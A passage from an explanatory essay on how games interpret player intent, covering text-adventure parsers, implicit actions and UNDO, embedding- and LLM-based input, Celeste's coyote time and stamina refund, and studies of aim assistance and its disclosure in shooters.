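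Ingold's motto is "ask more questions and make fewer guesses". He agrees that a right guess feels like magic, but a wrong one can confuse a beginner or, in a dangerous place, kill the character. The Inform manual puts more weight on avoiding silly questions, which remind players that they are dealing with a machine. The two approaches overlap, though, since Ingold keeps a rule that lets a game assume you want your own beer and not someone else's. Neither source gives figures for how often the parser picks what the player meant. The Inform 7 Handbook's *Helping the Parser* suggests avoiding the problem where possible by giving each object words that no other object shares.

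### Implicit actions

A player who types EAST in front of a closed door obviously wants it open. Eric Eve explains in *Implicit Action Reports* that a TADS game normally opens the door, prints "(first opening the door)" and moves the character through. PUT BALL IN BOX also makes the game pick up the ball first. These steps, which the player needs but did not ask for, are called implicit actions. Without them, the player gets a refusal ("You can't, because the door is in the way") and has to type the missing step.

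Eve recommends reporting these steps, because otherwise players may think they walked through a closed door, or wonder how they came to be holding something. If a step fails, the report changes to "(first trying to open the door)", followed by the reason. According to Inform 7's *Clarifying the parser's choice of something*, Inform similarly prints the name of the object it chose in brackets, but prints nothing if the candidates were identical coins. A report takes a second to read, needs no reply, and lets the player spot a wrong guess at once.

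The text a game prints also shows players what they can type. Eve warns that someone who reads "(first setting the priceless antique vase carefully down on the ground)" may later type the same phrase, so the game should understand it.

Game authors get several warnings about when not to use implicit actions, the plainest of which concerns danger. Inform's *Activities* shows how to stop a game from picking up curare, a poison, as a preliminary step, because players will not want to die as a result of the game's guess about their intentions. In TADS, if an author marks a poison as dangerous to drink, typing DRINK alone will not make the character swallow it, even if there is nothing else to drink.

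Puzzles are another exception. If the player has to work out that a stick will move a bird's nest, the game should not choose the stick automatically. Timed puzzles also raise a problem of fairness, because a player who types EAT GATEAU and lets the game pick it up uses one move fewer than a player who takes it with a separate command first. Inform's *The Big Sainsbury's*, a sample game set in a supermarket, corrects this by advancing the clock an extra minute for the automatic pickup.

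A preliminary step can also take effect even when the main action fails. In an example from the Inform 7 Handbook's *Action Processing*, the player types WEAR CROWN. The game picks up the crown for the player, then reports that the king has forbidden the player to touch it, but the player is still holding it. Checking for the prohibition before the preliminary step prevents this.

Several harmless steps can together cause harm. In the forum thread *Interrupting an Implicit Action*, a game author described a character who starts in a hammock and drops a pair of glasses when standing up. If the player types NORTH, the character stands, walks off and falls into a chasm before the player knows about the glasses. The author wanted a way to cancel the remaining steps once something important had happened. Reporting the steps would not have helped, because the player would have read the report after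 the fall.

### UNDO

Infocom introduced UNDO in *Beyond Zork* (1987). The command reverses the player's last move. It works even after death, although Inform's *Miscellaneous constants, scoring, quotations* calls it one of the system's "worst-kept secrets" and says the closing menu lists it only if the author chooses to.

UNDO makes wrong guesses easy to correct, as it did for DWIM. After a wrong guess, the player types two more entries, UNDO and a clearer command. If the parser instead displays a question whenever a command is unclear, the player types one more entry, the reply, every time. By this rough count, guessing saves typing whenever the parser is right more than half the time.

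UNDO can be this thorough because the whole world of the game is in the computer's memory. But if the game reaches for the stick and the nest moves, a player who takes back the move still knows the solution. This is a good reason to keep the rule about puzzles even in a game with UNDO. The need for the rule about poison depends more on whether players know UNDO exists, and beginners may not.

Authors can switch UNDO off, for example to stop players from retrying a random fight until they win. Inform 7's *Saving and Undoing* calls this risky, because players then can't undo the result of a small typing mistake.

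An override also has to work when the player tries to use it. In *Disambiguation/undo conflict*, Torbjörn Andersson reported a bug in one version of the Inform library. If a player typed GET THE, and then typed UNDO when the game asked what to get, the game could reply, "What do you want to undo?" The next version fixed the bug.

### Guess the verb

All of this helps only if the parser finds at least one reading of the command, and it finds none if the player's verb is not in the game's vocabulary. Players call this problem "guess the verb", because they know what they want to do but not which words the game accepts. *Cheap and Easy Open-Ended Text Input for Interactive Emergent Narrative* (Kreminski, 2024) describes the verbs in such games as notoriously hard to discover and the syntax as notoriously finicky.

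Inform's standard reply to BIFURCATE TREE is "That's not a verb I recognise." The reply is accurate, but players can't tell from it whether they had the wrong idea or only the wrong word, so they may give up on the right solution to a puzzle.

Authors responded by making games accept more phrasings. Inform's *Commands* shows how to redirect one action to another, so that an attempt to lower the volume sets the volume knob to 1, and advises authors to look for unhandled commands before testers find them. Authors can also have the game rewrite a command before parsing it, for example by removing "please" or changing GRAB to TAKE ALL.

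Better error messages help too. Inform has more than twenty, and when a command fails to match any of a verb's patterns, it prints the most informative message those patterns produced. Authors can add their own, so that STEER 385 gets the reply "There are only 360 degrees in a circle." They can also show beginners a sample command at the first prompt, or suggest typing HELP after an error.

Designers want these messages to be helpful only up to a point. Infocom's games typically replied "I don't know the word 'tarantula'", which reveals that the game contains no tarantula. Inform's standard messages are deliberately vaguer, so that players can't find out what is in a game by trying words. Some authors prefer Infocom's style, and an add-on restores it.

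All these remedies still require the author to predict what players will type. Another solution is to show every available action as a button. Versu, a storytelling system by Richard Evans and Emily Short, did this, but Kreminski reports that the number of buttons sometimes confused people.

### Free text

*Façade* (2005), by Michael Mateas and Andrew Stern, lets the player type any line of dialogue to a quarrelling couple. The program uses hand-written rules to sort each line into one of a limited set of conversational moves, such as agreeing or flirting, and the couple react to the move. Players don't have to guess which verbs the program accepts, but because they can't see how it classified a line, they can't tell whether a character took offence at the remark or the program misclassified it. Building such a parser takes so much work that, according to Kreminski, very few games have shipped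 with one.

Kreminski's own technique, Play What I Mean, needs far less work. The player types a phrase, and a ready-made language model small enough to run on the player's device turns it into a list of numbers called an embedding. Phrases with similar meanings get similar embeddings. The program has a short description of each action currently available, such as ordering a particular drink, and ranks the actions by how close their embeddings are to that of the player's phrase. It then shows all the actions as buttons, with closer matches in darker colours and the top three enlarged, and acts only when the player clicks one.

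When tested in the demonstration game's bar, "get hammered", "gimme something autumnal" and "gotta stay hydrated" each brought a suitable action to the top, but "sober up" did not. Kreminski does not explain why, but embeddings often put opposites close together because people use them in similar contexts. Kreminski reports that a few test phrases failed but gives no count.

The buttons make these mistakes nearly harmless. An earlier system by Chen and colleagues (2020) matched typed phrases to recorded lines of dialogue in much the same way, but it played the closest line automatically, so a bad match could derail the conversation. Play What I Mean is as predictable as a menu, because the player sees exactly which action will happen. But every turn takes an extra click, and players can do only what is on the list. The list would also give away the answer to a puzzle like the one with the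 stick and the nest.

*Intra*, a game Ian Bicking wrote up in 2025, has no such list. The player can type anything, and a large language model interprets it in two steps. The first step rewrites the input as an attempt. "Open the door" becomes "Player attempts to open the door", and "Marta and Ama get into a disagreement" becomes an attempt to provoke a disagreement between the two characters. Without this step, players could make things happen by asserting them. Bicking points out that an ordinary parser treats LUNGE FOR THE AXE and GET AXE as the same command, but a language model reacts to every word, including words the designer would like it to ignore.

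In the second step, the model receives the situation, the attempted action and a random dice roll, and answers a fixed series of questions: whether the action is possible, whether it is trivially easy, what happens if it succeeds or fails, and how hard it is. The model then decides the outcome, and may ignore the roll. Bicking's code tracks certain facts, such as where the player is and whether a door is locked. The first door unlocks only if the model includes a particular tag in its reply, which it is instructed to do if the player tries anything related to unlocking the door or using the computer pad beside it.

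This removes the guess-the-verb problem for that door, because any reasonable phrasing will open it. Most other outcomes add text to the story without changing the facts the code tracks. The game also becomes much harder to predict, because the same command can succeed once and fail the next time. Bicking admits that even he doesn't know what it would mean to be good at the game.

The game is also slow to respond, and players can easily trick the model into giving them what they want. Bicking did not much mind the tricks, since players would only be cheating at their own game and paying for the model themselves, but he expected cheating to become a major problem if several people shared the same world.

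## Celeste: correcting small errors of timing and position

A text adventure can wait for the player to clarify a command, but an action game can't stop in mid-jump to do so. In *Celeste* (2018), the player guides a young woman, Madeline, up a mountain by running, jumping, climbing and dashing past spikes, and the game updates 60 times a second. When the player presses a button slightly too early or too late, the game has to interpret the press immediately.

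In Maddy Makes Games' *Celeste & Forgiveness*, the game's director, Maddy Thorson, lists ten techniques for correcting small errors of timing and position, and doubts that the team invented any of them. Most accept an input that is slightly early, slightly late or a few pixels off. Wiltshire's *Why Celeste's dash feels great* quotes Thorson's co-developer Noel Berry as saying that much of the code was based on "what we think the player wants to do".

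### Late and early jumps

For a moment after Madeline runs off a ledge, the player can still make her jump. Designers call this coyote time, after the cartoon coyote who runs off cliffs and falls only once he notices. GDQuest's *Coyote Time*, a programming tutorial, shows how little code it takes. The game measures how long the character has been falling and accepts a jump if the time is below a limit, typically 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, or 6 to 12 frames at 60 frames a second. It also has to exclude characters who left the ground by jumping, or players could jump again in midair.

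*Celeste* lets players jump for a moment after they run off a ledge. Its developers published the code that controls Madeline, the player character, which is about 5,400 lines long according to Rock Paper Shotgun's *Celeste shares its movement code for all to peer at*. The setting for this grace period is called JumpGraceTime. DGMI Wiki's *Coyote Time* gives the limit as 5 frames, or about 0.08 seconds. The same page gives 18 frames, or 0.3 seconds, for the much faster *Neon White*.

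Jump buffering, a form of input buffering, corrects the opposite mistake, pressing jump too early. If the player presses jump just before Madeline lands and keeps holding the button, the game stores the press and makes her jump on the frame she touches the ground. Without buffering, the press would have no effect, because she can't jump in mid-air. The only figure for how long *Celeste* stores a press, again 5 frames, comes from GameJuice, an unsigned web page. For other games, *Designing Game Feel* (Pichlmair and Johansen, 2020), a survey of more than 200 sources, reports 1 to 2 frames for a Mario game and 0.23 seconds, or about 14 frames, for *Braid*.

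The longer a game stores a press, the more likely the player is to have changed their mind. People take roughly a quarter of a second to react to something they see. In 5 frames, a player can hardly notice a new danger and decide not to jump, but 14 frames is nearly long enough. *Braid* may be able to store a press that long because its players can rewind time and undo the jump.

Even a short buffer can cause an unwanted jump. Suppose a player tries to jump off a wall but is too far away, so nothing happens. Madeline lands four frames later with the button still down, and the stored press makes her hop, perhaps into spikes. The player wanted to jump from the wall, and now wants her to stand still. Letting go of the button before she lands should cancel the jump, but few people can do that within four frames.

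### Corners, walls and the direction of a dash

*Celeste* also corrects small errors of position. If Madeline hits her head on the corner of a block, the game nudges her sideways around it. Kanor, a developer who wanted to copy the effect, adds in the forum post *Corner Correction (like in Celeste)* that she loses no speed. If she clips a corner while dashing sideways, the game lifts her onto the ledge. Designers call both adjustments corner correction.

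Berry told Wiltshire that the correction for a dash is only one or two pixels. That is a small fraction of the roughly 36 pixels Madeline covers in a dash at full speed, which lasts 0.15 seconds, or 9 frames. TASVideos, a site for speedruns planned frame by frame with software, gives the speed as 4 pixels a frame. Berry and Thorson chose the size of the correction by watching friends play. The friends would hit the same wall repeatedly without realizing that anything was wrong with the game, so asking them would not have revealed the problem.

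Madeline can also jump off a wall that she isn't quite touching, as long as she is within 2 pixels of it. The screen is only 320 pixels wide, and levels are made of square tiles 8 pixels wide, so 2 pixels is a quarter of a tile. The game is more lenient with a wall jump during an upward dash because that move demands more precision. Thorson remembers the limit for it as about 5 pixels, more than half a tile.

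The developers were much less willing to correct the direction of a dash, even though dashing the wrong way is the most common complaint about the game. Madeline can dash in eight directions. Many games widen the range of joystick angles that count as a common direction, but *Celeste* gives all eight nearly equal ranges, with slightly wider ones only for the two downward diagonals. The levels need dashes in every direction, and widening the range for "up" would narrow the range for "up and to the right", so players who wanted the diagonal would get the wrong dash more often. Accepting a late jump carries less risk of this kind of error, because a player who presses jump just past a ledge almost certainly wants to jump.

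Berry also considered reading the joystick over several frames, but a player who flicks it very quickly could get a direction they didn't intend. The developers decided to use only the stick's current position.

### Changing one jump into another

The most elaborate correction in *Celeste* is the stamina refund. Madeline can cling to a wall, but climbing uses up stamina. From the wall, she can make a climb jump, which goes straight up and uses a lot of stamina, or an ordinary wall jump, which pushes her strongly away from the wall and uses none. Maddy Makes Games describes them as "two very different actions with very similar inputs". The player presses the same jump button for both and changes only the direction on the stick.

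Suppose Madeline is clinging to a wall on her right, and the player wants her to leap left. The player should push left and press jump together, but pushes left four frames late. The timing here is invented, but the steps follow Thorson's description:

| Frame | What the player does | What the game does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Presses jump, with no direction held | Starts a climb jump and deducts its stamina |
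| 1–3 | Still holds no direction | Moves Madeline up alongside the wall |
| 4 | Pushes left | Returns the stamina and pushes Madeline left, as in a wall jump |
| 5 onwards | Keeps holding left | Continues the wall jump |

The input at frame 0 could come from a player who wants to go up or from one who wants to go left but is slow with the stick. The game acts on one interpretation immediately and changes the jump if the next input supports the other. Waiting for that input would delay every climb jump, including those the player entered correctly.

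This works because the two jumps begin in much the same way. Madeline rises in either case, so after four frames the only differences are the stamina she has spent, which the game can restore exactly, and a little missing sideways movement. A dash would be much harder to convert, because four frames in the wrong direction would move Madeline 16 pixels, or two tiles, and might already have killed her.

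The refund also differs from UNDO in a text adventure, which helps only players who notice a mistake and decide to reverse it. In *Celeste*, the player corrects the game's mistake by pushing the stick left, which they were about to do anyway, so they may never learn that the game misread their input.

According to TASVideos, the game converts the jump only if the player was not already holding left or right when they pressed the button. This limits the correction to cases in which the first input did not specify a direction. But a player who wants to jump straight up and then drift gently away from the wall can produce the same two inputs, and will get a much stronger push than they wanted.

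TASVideos describes this feature as a safety mechanism for new players, but expert players exploit it. They make a climb jump, push away from the wall to get the stamina back, then return to the wall and repeat, which lets them climb without losing stamina. They also use the sideways push to turn round quickly or lose speed. If Madeline grabs the wall while standing on the ground, the jump uses no stamina, but the game "refunds" it anyway, giving her enough for an extra climb jump. These exploits do no harm in a single-player game, and Thorson has welcomed expert techniques, telling Vice that many of these players understand the movement system better than the person who programmed it.

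### Why players rarely object

When the player presses jump just after a ledge or just before a landing, the game usually only has to decide whether to jump or do nothing. If an unwanted jump does about as much harm as a missing one, Horvitz's formula sets the threshold for jumping at 50%, and a player who has just pressed the button is far more likely than that to want a jump. The corrections also change the result by only a few frames or pixels, and the player still decides where to go.

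The player sees the result within a frame or two, and can often steer out of a mistake. If Madeline dies, she restarts in the same room, so a wrong guess usually means only another attempt. But the player earns each of the game's 26 golden strawberries by finishing a level without dying, and near the end of such a run, one unwanted hop can waste the whole attempt. The guess is as likely to be right as in ordinary play, but an error does much more harm.

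A commenter in Hacker News' *Guide to implementing 2D platformers* makes the more basic objection that if designers build levels around the extra frames and pixels, experts find the game as hard as before, and beginners have to learn rules that nobody has told them. This would be true of a gap that Madeline could cross only by jumping three frames after leaving the ledge, because players who relied on the visible edge would jump too early. But if she can cross by jumping from the edge, the extra frames still help players who aim for it and jump slightly late. Designers therefore have to test that each level can be completed without the help.

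### Two kinds of frustration

Not all frustration in a game is bad. Someone who dies thirty times in a difficult room may be annoyed and still want to continue, because they came for the difficulty. But if they press jump and Madeline falls, they are annoyed that the controls did not respond.

*Design Out Helplessness* (Aytemiz, 2022) similarly distinguishes failures that belong to a game's intended challenge, called in-loop, from those that don't, called out-of-loop. Players can fail because they don't know which button to press, can't tell what the screen is showing, or carry out a good plan badly. In a platform game, the last kind of failure is normally part of the intended challenge.

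Coyote time lets players jump for a few frames after leaving a ledge, which removes failures that are their own fault but feel like the game's. A jump that comes three frames late is strictly a failure of execution, so it would count as part of the challenge. But people can't reliably perceive three frames, so they remember pressing the button at the edge and conclude that the game didn't register the press.

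Lusty, in *When should assistance in Games be emphasised?*, a student dissertation, tried to measure the effect of such help on eight players. Each played three versions of a simple 3D platform game. The first had no help. The second had hidden help, including coyote time and jump buffering. The third added help that players could see, such as a marker showing where they would land and a safety net. Players then rated each version out of 10:

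| Average rating | No help | Hidden help | Visible help |
|---|---|---|---|
| How skilful they felt | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.63 |
| How much fun they had | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.63 |
| How hard it was | 5.5 | 5.25 | 5.63 |

These ratings don't support Lusty's conclusion that hidden help always improved the experience. They barely differ, and with eight players even a larger difference could easily be chance. The figures may also be wrong, since the individual scores in the appendix for how skilful players felt without help average 6.6, not 5.5. The hidden version also let players cut a jump short by releasing the button, which some found harder to control, so the experiment did not isolate the effects of coyote time or buffering.

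The players' comments are more useful. Most of those who liked the hidden version praised its jump without identifying the separate corrections behind it. One player wrote that the version without help was not challenging, "but the controls did make it a little frustrating at times". The appendix lists that player's difficulty rating as 7 out of 10. If the entry is correct, the rating probably reflected the controls more than the challenge, and a designer who saw only the number might have made the level easier. A better study would ask about the controls and the challenge separately and count how many jumps succeeded only because of the extra frames.

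### Assist Mode

*Celeste*'s hidden corrections leave most of the challenge in place, so some people still find the game too hard. Its Assist Mode lets them change the rules from a menu. They can give Madeline unlimited stamina or extra mid-air dashes, make her invincible, or slow the game down, which at half speed gives them twice as long to time each jump.

Assist Mode lets players choose the help they want, so the game doesn't have to guess. It would be very hard to infer from button presses how much challenge someone wants, because a player who has died fifty times may be enjoying the struggle or about to give up. Disability makes the inference harder still, since a player with limited hand movement may want a demanding game at a slower speed. Asking takes little effort here, because players can open the menu whenever they like and their answer applies to the whole game. Asking about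 each late jump would be absurd, and few players would know to request a 2-pixel limit for wall jumps. Blizzard Watch's *Developers have been subtly cheating to help us win* (2020) discusses both Assist Mode and the hidden corrections in *Celeste*. Its writer was pleased to learn about the corrections, having always felt that the game was on the player's side.

Some Nintendo games detect that a player is struggling but let the player decide whether to accept help. Lusty describes how *Super Mario 3D Land* produces a special power-up after five deaths in a row in the same section. The player can collect it to make Mario invincible for the rest of the level, or walk past it. Players who never fail that often never see it.

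Smart Steering in the *Mario Kart* series intervenes more forcefully by turning karts back towards the road. This helps beginners who drift off by accident, but it also stops players from taking shortcuts off the road. Players can switch the feature off, and an antenna on the kart shows when it is on.

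## Aim assistance in shooting games

In a first-person shooter, the player sees the scene through a character's eyes and aims by moving a crosshair over an opponent. A player whose shot narrowly misses almost certainly meant to hit someone, but several opponents may be standing near the crosshair. Correcting the shot can therefore be riskier than accepting a late jump in *Celeste*, because the game also has to choose which opponent to hit.

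Nearly all shooters made for game controllers correct the player's aim to some extent, because thumbsticks are less precise than a mouse. *Supporting Aim Assistance Algorithms through a Rapidly Trainable, Personalized Model* (Schneider and Graham, 2023) gives *Halo*, *Call of Duty* and *Fortnite* as examples. Most of the published experiments instead study aim assistance as a way to help weaker players compete with stronger ones.

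### Five techniques

Aim assistance builds on Fitts's law, a formula that the psychologist Paul Fitts published in 1954. It predicts how long people take to point at something:

time = a + b × log₂(D/W + 1)

D is the distance to the target, W is its width, and a and b are constants measured for each pointing device. The logarithm is called the index of difficulty. A target 1 cm wide and 15 cm away has an index of 4. Doubling its width or halving its distance reduces the index to about 3.1. Aim assistance has much the same effect without visibly moving or enlarging anything.

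*Player Balancing for First-Person Shooter Games* (Vicencio-Moreira, 2016), a master's thesis at the University of Saskatchewan, describes five techniques and tests them in a purpose-built game, *Mega Robot Shootout*. Each technique has a level, L, from 1 (weakest) to 10 (strongest). The formulas below come from the first experiments.

When the player presses a key, target lock turns their view towards the nearest opponent's head. At level L, the view turns by 1/(13 − L) of the remaining angle in each frame, which is a fifth at level 8 and a third at level 10. At level 10, a quarter-turn takes about 0.15 seconds.

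Target gravity needs no key press. It draws the crosshair towards a point that depends on the positions of all the visible opponents. If the player is at p₀ and the opponents are at p₁, p₂ and so on, the game gives each opponent a weight and takes the weighted average of their positions:

wᵢ = L / (|p₀ − pᵢ|² + 1)

p_w = Σ wᵢpᵢ / Σ wᵢ

If the player moves the mouse towards p_w, the weighted average of the opponents' positions, the game moves the crosshair further in that direction, and faster at higher levels. The weights depend on how far each opponent is from the player, not from the crosshair. If one opponent is 10 metres away and another 20, the nearer one gets about four times the weight, even if the player is aiming almost exactly at the farther one. p_w is then about a fifth of the way from the nearer opponent to the farther one, where there may be no opponent.

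Sticky targets slow the crosshair while it is over an opponent. The game divides the mouse's movement by L + 4, where L is the assistance level, so at level 8 the player has to move the mouse 12 times as far as usual to cross the target. This helps the player stop on an opponent but doesn't help them reach one.

An area cursor replaces the single point at the centre of the crosshair with a larger area, as if the player were firing a fatter bullet. At level L, the size of the area is 10 + 5L pixels, or 50 pixels at level 8. If it covers several opponents, the game picks the one closest to the centre.

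Bullet magnetism bends a shot towards an opponent. The game calculates how close the shot would have passed to the opponent without bending, in units of roughly a centimetre. If that distance is at most 9L, where L is the assistance level, the shot hits the opponent's body, or the head if it would have hit the body anyway. If the distance is above 9L but at most 100L + 60, the shot bends part of the way and still misses, which makes the player's aim look better than it was. At level 8, these limits are about 72 cm and 8.6 metres.

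### From a shooting gallery to a warehouse

Bateman, Mandryk and colleagues had already tried some of these techniques in a two-dimensional shooting gallery in *Target Assistance for Subtly Balancing Competitive Play* (2011). Area cursors and target gravity both narrowed the gap between strong and weak players. Three further studies tested all five techniques in three dimensions. Vicencio-Moreira, Mandryk and colleagues first published the results in *The Effectiveness (or Lack Thereof) of Aim-Assist Techniques* (2014).

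In the first study, 12 people fired a sniper rifle at stationary targets in a shooting gallery. The targets appeared in seven waves of six, and players had ten seconds per wave to shoot as many as possible. Everyone played one round with each technique at level 8 and one without help.

The second study was much more like a real game. Sixteen people, half of them novices, went through a building with 12 robots that moved and shot back, and eight friendly turtles that players had to avoid shooting. The main weapon was an assault rifle, which needed about ten hits to the body or five to the head to destroy a robot. After two practice runs, each person played 12 more, covering every technique at levels 2 and 8.

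The third study tested which features of the realistic level mattered. Fifteen people played a level half as long, with six robots. One version had the assault rifle and no turtles, and the other had a sniper rifle and four turtles. The researchers left out target lock because players had found it too obvious.

This table lists the measures on which each technique, at level 8, was significantly better than no help:

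| | Gallery | Full level | Short level, no turtles | Short level, sniper rifle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target lock | Hits, headshots, kills | Hits, headshots, time, deaths | Not tested | Not tested |
| Bullet magnetism | Hits, headshots, kills | Headshots, deaths | Hits, headshots, time, deaths | Headshots, time |
| Area cursor | Hits, kills | None | Hits | Hits, time |
| Sticky targets | Hits | None | None | None |
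| Target gravity | None | None | Headshots | None |

Even in the gallery, players made fewer kills with target gravity than with no help. The averaging may be the cause, since six targets in view would pull the crosshair towards a point among them.

### Why some techniques held up better

In the gallery, it didn't matter which target players shot, but in the full level they often wanted to hit a particular robot and avoid the turtles. Target gravity could pull the crosshair away from that robot, and players then had to correct for the assistance while fighting the robots. Developers can exclude friendly characters from the target gravity calculation, but software can't easily determine which of two enemies a player wants to shoot first.

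Sticky targets worked less well on moving opponents, because a slowed crosshair makes it harder to follow a robot walking sideways. Some commercial games deal with this by moving the crosshair along with the opponent, but the version in these studies did not.

Bullet magnetism and the area cursor take effect only after the player has fired. Vicencio-Moreira suggests that they worked better because they did not interfere with the player's movements. The crosshair's position at the moment of firing is also a much better clue to the intended target than its position halfway through a movement. Mistakes do less harm too, because a bullet that bends towards the wrong robot wastes one shot but doesn't make the player aim again, as a drifting crosshair does.

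Other objects in the scene can interfere with both techniques. In their research review *Aim Assistance in Video Games*, Kostic, Kisic and colleagues (2026) warn that bullet magnetism can pick the wrong target in a crowded scene, and that players notice when they hit someone they weren't aiming at.

The studies are less clear about how much the turtles mattered. Bullet magnetism improved more measures once the turtles were gone, but the level was also shorter, with fewer robots and different players. The ranking of the techniques is also uncertain because the researchers chose the strength of each one separately, which Vicencio-Moreira says makes direct comparisons invalid. Bullet magnetism also had an advantage over the area cursor because it steered shots towards the head, where they did twice as much damage.

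### Matches between unequal players

The researchers then tried bullet magnetism and the area cursor in matches between people. Ten novices each played an expert in five-minute one-on-one rounds, and the player with more kills won. The level of help equaled the number of kills a player was behind, so someone losing 5–1 got level 4 help.

The area cursor made players significantly more accurate, but neither technique made the scores significantly closer. Vicencio-Moreira gives several reasons. Some novices were still struggling with the controls and seldom fired. Others got lost, while the experts quickly learned the map and collected health packs after each fight. The help also came too late, because it became strong only after a novice had fallen well behind.

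Schneider and Graham conclude that a game should measure aiming ability directly instead of inferring it from the score. They built a model that predicts how close to a target a person can aim, and in an online test with 72 people, it needed only a few shots from each. Using this model would solve the problem of late help, but a novice who can't find the opponent would still lose.

For the second attempt, the researchers recruited 15 pairs of players: five novice-expert, five novice-intermediate, and five intermediate-expert. They made both techniques much stronger from the start. A player one kill behind could hit an opponent with a shot that would have passed 96 cm away, compared with 12 cm in the first attempt.

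They also added two new versions of bullet magnetism. The first, Delay, kept a little help going for 30 seconds after the scores drew level, because novices in trial runs had often caught up with the expert, lost their help and never taken the lead. The second, Combo, showed both players where the opponent was, even through walls, and changed how much damage shots did. At level 10, the weaker player could kill with two shots to the body and survive 50.

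Bullet magnetism, Delay and Combo all reduced the gap in scores, though the reduction was significant only between novices and experts. The lead changed hands 0.2 times per match without help and 1.2 times with Combo. The stronger player still usually won. Weaker players won none of the 15 matches without help, and 4 of the 14 with a recorded result under Combo.

Combo gave novices information and extra strength as well as better aim, so it helped with some of the problems that had made the first attempt fail. But the researchers had also removed healing and added a small map that showed both players where their opponent was in every round, including those without help. Combo might do less well on a map where experts can still collect health packs.

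### What players thought was fair

After each round, the players in the second attempt said whether it had been fair. The table shows how many of the 15 in each group said yes:

| | No help | Area cursor | Bullet magnetism | Delay | Combo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker players | 8 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 13 |
| Stronger players | 11 | 9 | 11 | 8 | 10 |

The weaker players clearly leaned towards calling the assisted rounds fair. Vicencio-Moreira also concludes that help did not make matches seem less fair to the stronger players, but the evidence is weak. The statistical tests checked whether each count differed from an even split, not whether help had changed it. The drop from 11 to 8 could be chance, or some stronger players may have minded the help.

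Both players enjoyed the matches more with Delay or Combo than without help. The weaker players also felt more competent with Combo. The stronger players felt no more competent, so they probably enjoyed the matches more because they were closer.

The researchers found no effect on autonomy, which their questionnaire defined as how far players felt that their decisions and actions were their own. This is only partly reassuring. Bullet magnetism leaves the player free to move, aim and fire, and changes only the bullet's path after the shot. But players who don't know that the game is bending their bullets can't report whether they mind, and on average players rated how much help they had received between 2 and 4 on a scale from 0 to 10.

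### Telling players about the help

Designers have generally assumed that they should hide aim assistance. Weaker players who know about it may credit the game for their success, and stronger players may feel cheated. Researchers have directly studied the effects of disclosing it since at least 2016, when Depping and colleagues published *How Disclosing Skill Assistance Affects Play Experience in a Multiplayer First-Person Shooter Game*.

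The evidence so far does not support the assumption. *Towards Handicapping for Online Competitive Video Games* (Gordon, Kavanagh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten studies of ways to even out matches and found that telling players about the help did not reduce their enjoyment. In several of the studies, players who knew about the help felt more competent and more absorbed in the game. SurfNet's *Player Balancing Techniques for Games* reports that the less skilled players in the two-dimensional shooting gallery still thought the help was good for playing in a group after learning they had received it.

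Sako, Ikeda and colleagues (2025), in *How Can Assistance and Its Disclosure Promote Fairness in Inclusive Esports?*, studied matches between four people with upper-limb disabilities and five without. The game helped players by moving the crosshair towards the opponent, at one of three levels depending on the player's skill. Each person played with and without help, and with and without disclosure of that help.

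Help reduced the average difference in score from 556 points to between 282 and 344. The disabled players won at most one match in each condition without help, and three to five in each condition with it. Both groups rated the assisted matches as fairer and more enjoyable. Disclosing the help made no noticeable difference to the results or ratings, though with nine players the study could have detected only a large effect.

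In interviews, seven of the nine players said the game should disclose the help. None of the disabled players felt a need to hide it. Novices without disabilities wanted to know about the help because knowing would make losing easier to accept. Skilled players did not much care, because they expected to win anyway.

The researchers showed recordings to 29 spectators, who also rated the assisted matches as fairer and more enjoyable. Spectators without disabilities judged the unassisted matches more harshly than disabled spectators did. Sako and colleagues suggest that the non-disabled spectators may have assumed disabled people always need help. A designer who turned on assistance for every disabled player would make the same assumption.

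### Does help stop people from learning to aim?

If a shot that misses by half a metre still counts as a hit, the player may never learn to aim properly. Research on how people learn movements raises a similar worry, called the guidance hypothesis, that learners can come to depend on help and do worse when it stops.

In *Does Helping Hurt?*, Gutwin, Vicencio-Moreira and Mandryk (2016) tested the guidance hypothesis, which predicts that people who rely on help during practice learn less. They compared people who learned a shooter with aim assistance and people who learned it without. Kostic and colleagues report that the assisted group performed better and felt more competent while it had the help. After the researchers removed the help, the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they had improved. Gordon and colleagues also conclude that the longer-term evidence counts against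 the hypothesis.

A small harm is still possible, and other kinds of help may be worse. Tullis, Goldstone and Hanson (2015), in *The extent and arrangement of assistance during training impacts test performance*, gave people different schedules of help while they learned an unfamiliar mouse movement, and found that the amount and timing of the help affected how well they later did without it. *Visual assistance may impede sensorimotor learning* raises a similar concern about games for patients recovering their movement. Its 24 participants steered an aeroplane by rotating a wrist while the screen showed them doing better than they were. Patients need the skill after the game ends, but someone playing a shooter with friends may be happy to keep the help permanently.

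### Hidden help and the chance to refuse it

The argument for hiding help is that players enjoy the result but dislike seeing how it works. A player who sees every bullet bend is likely to feel less proud of a hit, and strong target gravity can make people feel that someone else is aiming for them. In the second set of matches, the weaker players felt more competent as their scores improved, but they might not have felt as competent if the game had announced each corrected shot.

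But players can't refuse help they don't know about, and some would rather lose 15–2 knowing that both kills were their own. Hidden help also makes mistakes harder to correct. If a bullet bends towards the wrong robot, players who know about the assistance can reduce it, while those who don't may blame their own aim and try to fix a fault they don't have. Opponents also have an interest in knowing, since the help affects who wins.

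A game can tell players that help exists without pointing it out each time it acts, so the two sides conflict less than they seem to. Schneider and Graham note that players may find conspicuous help disruptive even if they know the game includes it. The players in Vicencio-Moreira's matches knew beforehand that some rounds might include help, so their enjoyment supports making help hard to notice, but not hiding that it exists.

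A setting that players can see before the match and switch off would keep most of the benefits of subtle help while still letting them refuse it. Gordon and colleagues report that a well-chosen fixed level of help may keep players more engaged than one that changes with the score, and two friends could agree on a fixed level beforehand. But the choice affects both of them, because the stronger player gets a dull match if the weaker one refuses help.

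Many sports compensate for differences in skill with a score handicap, which both sides know about and which doesn't change the play itself. In a shooter, the weaker player could start with a five-kill lead, and the game would not have to guess whom anyone was aiming at. Gordon and colleagues found no study that had tried this kind of handicap. Of the 27 methods they classified, 18 changed the game for both players, eight changed it only for the weaker player and one only for the stronger. A head start would make the final score closer, but it would not help a novice hit more targets.

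## Robot arms and a Minecraft assistant that share control with a person

In a shooter with target gravity, the player and the game both move the crosshair. Roboticists call a similar arrangement shared control. A person steers a robot arm with a joystick while the robot estimates which object the person is reaching for, and the motors receive a blend of their two commands.

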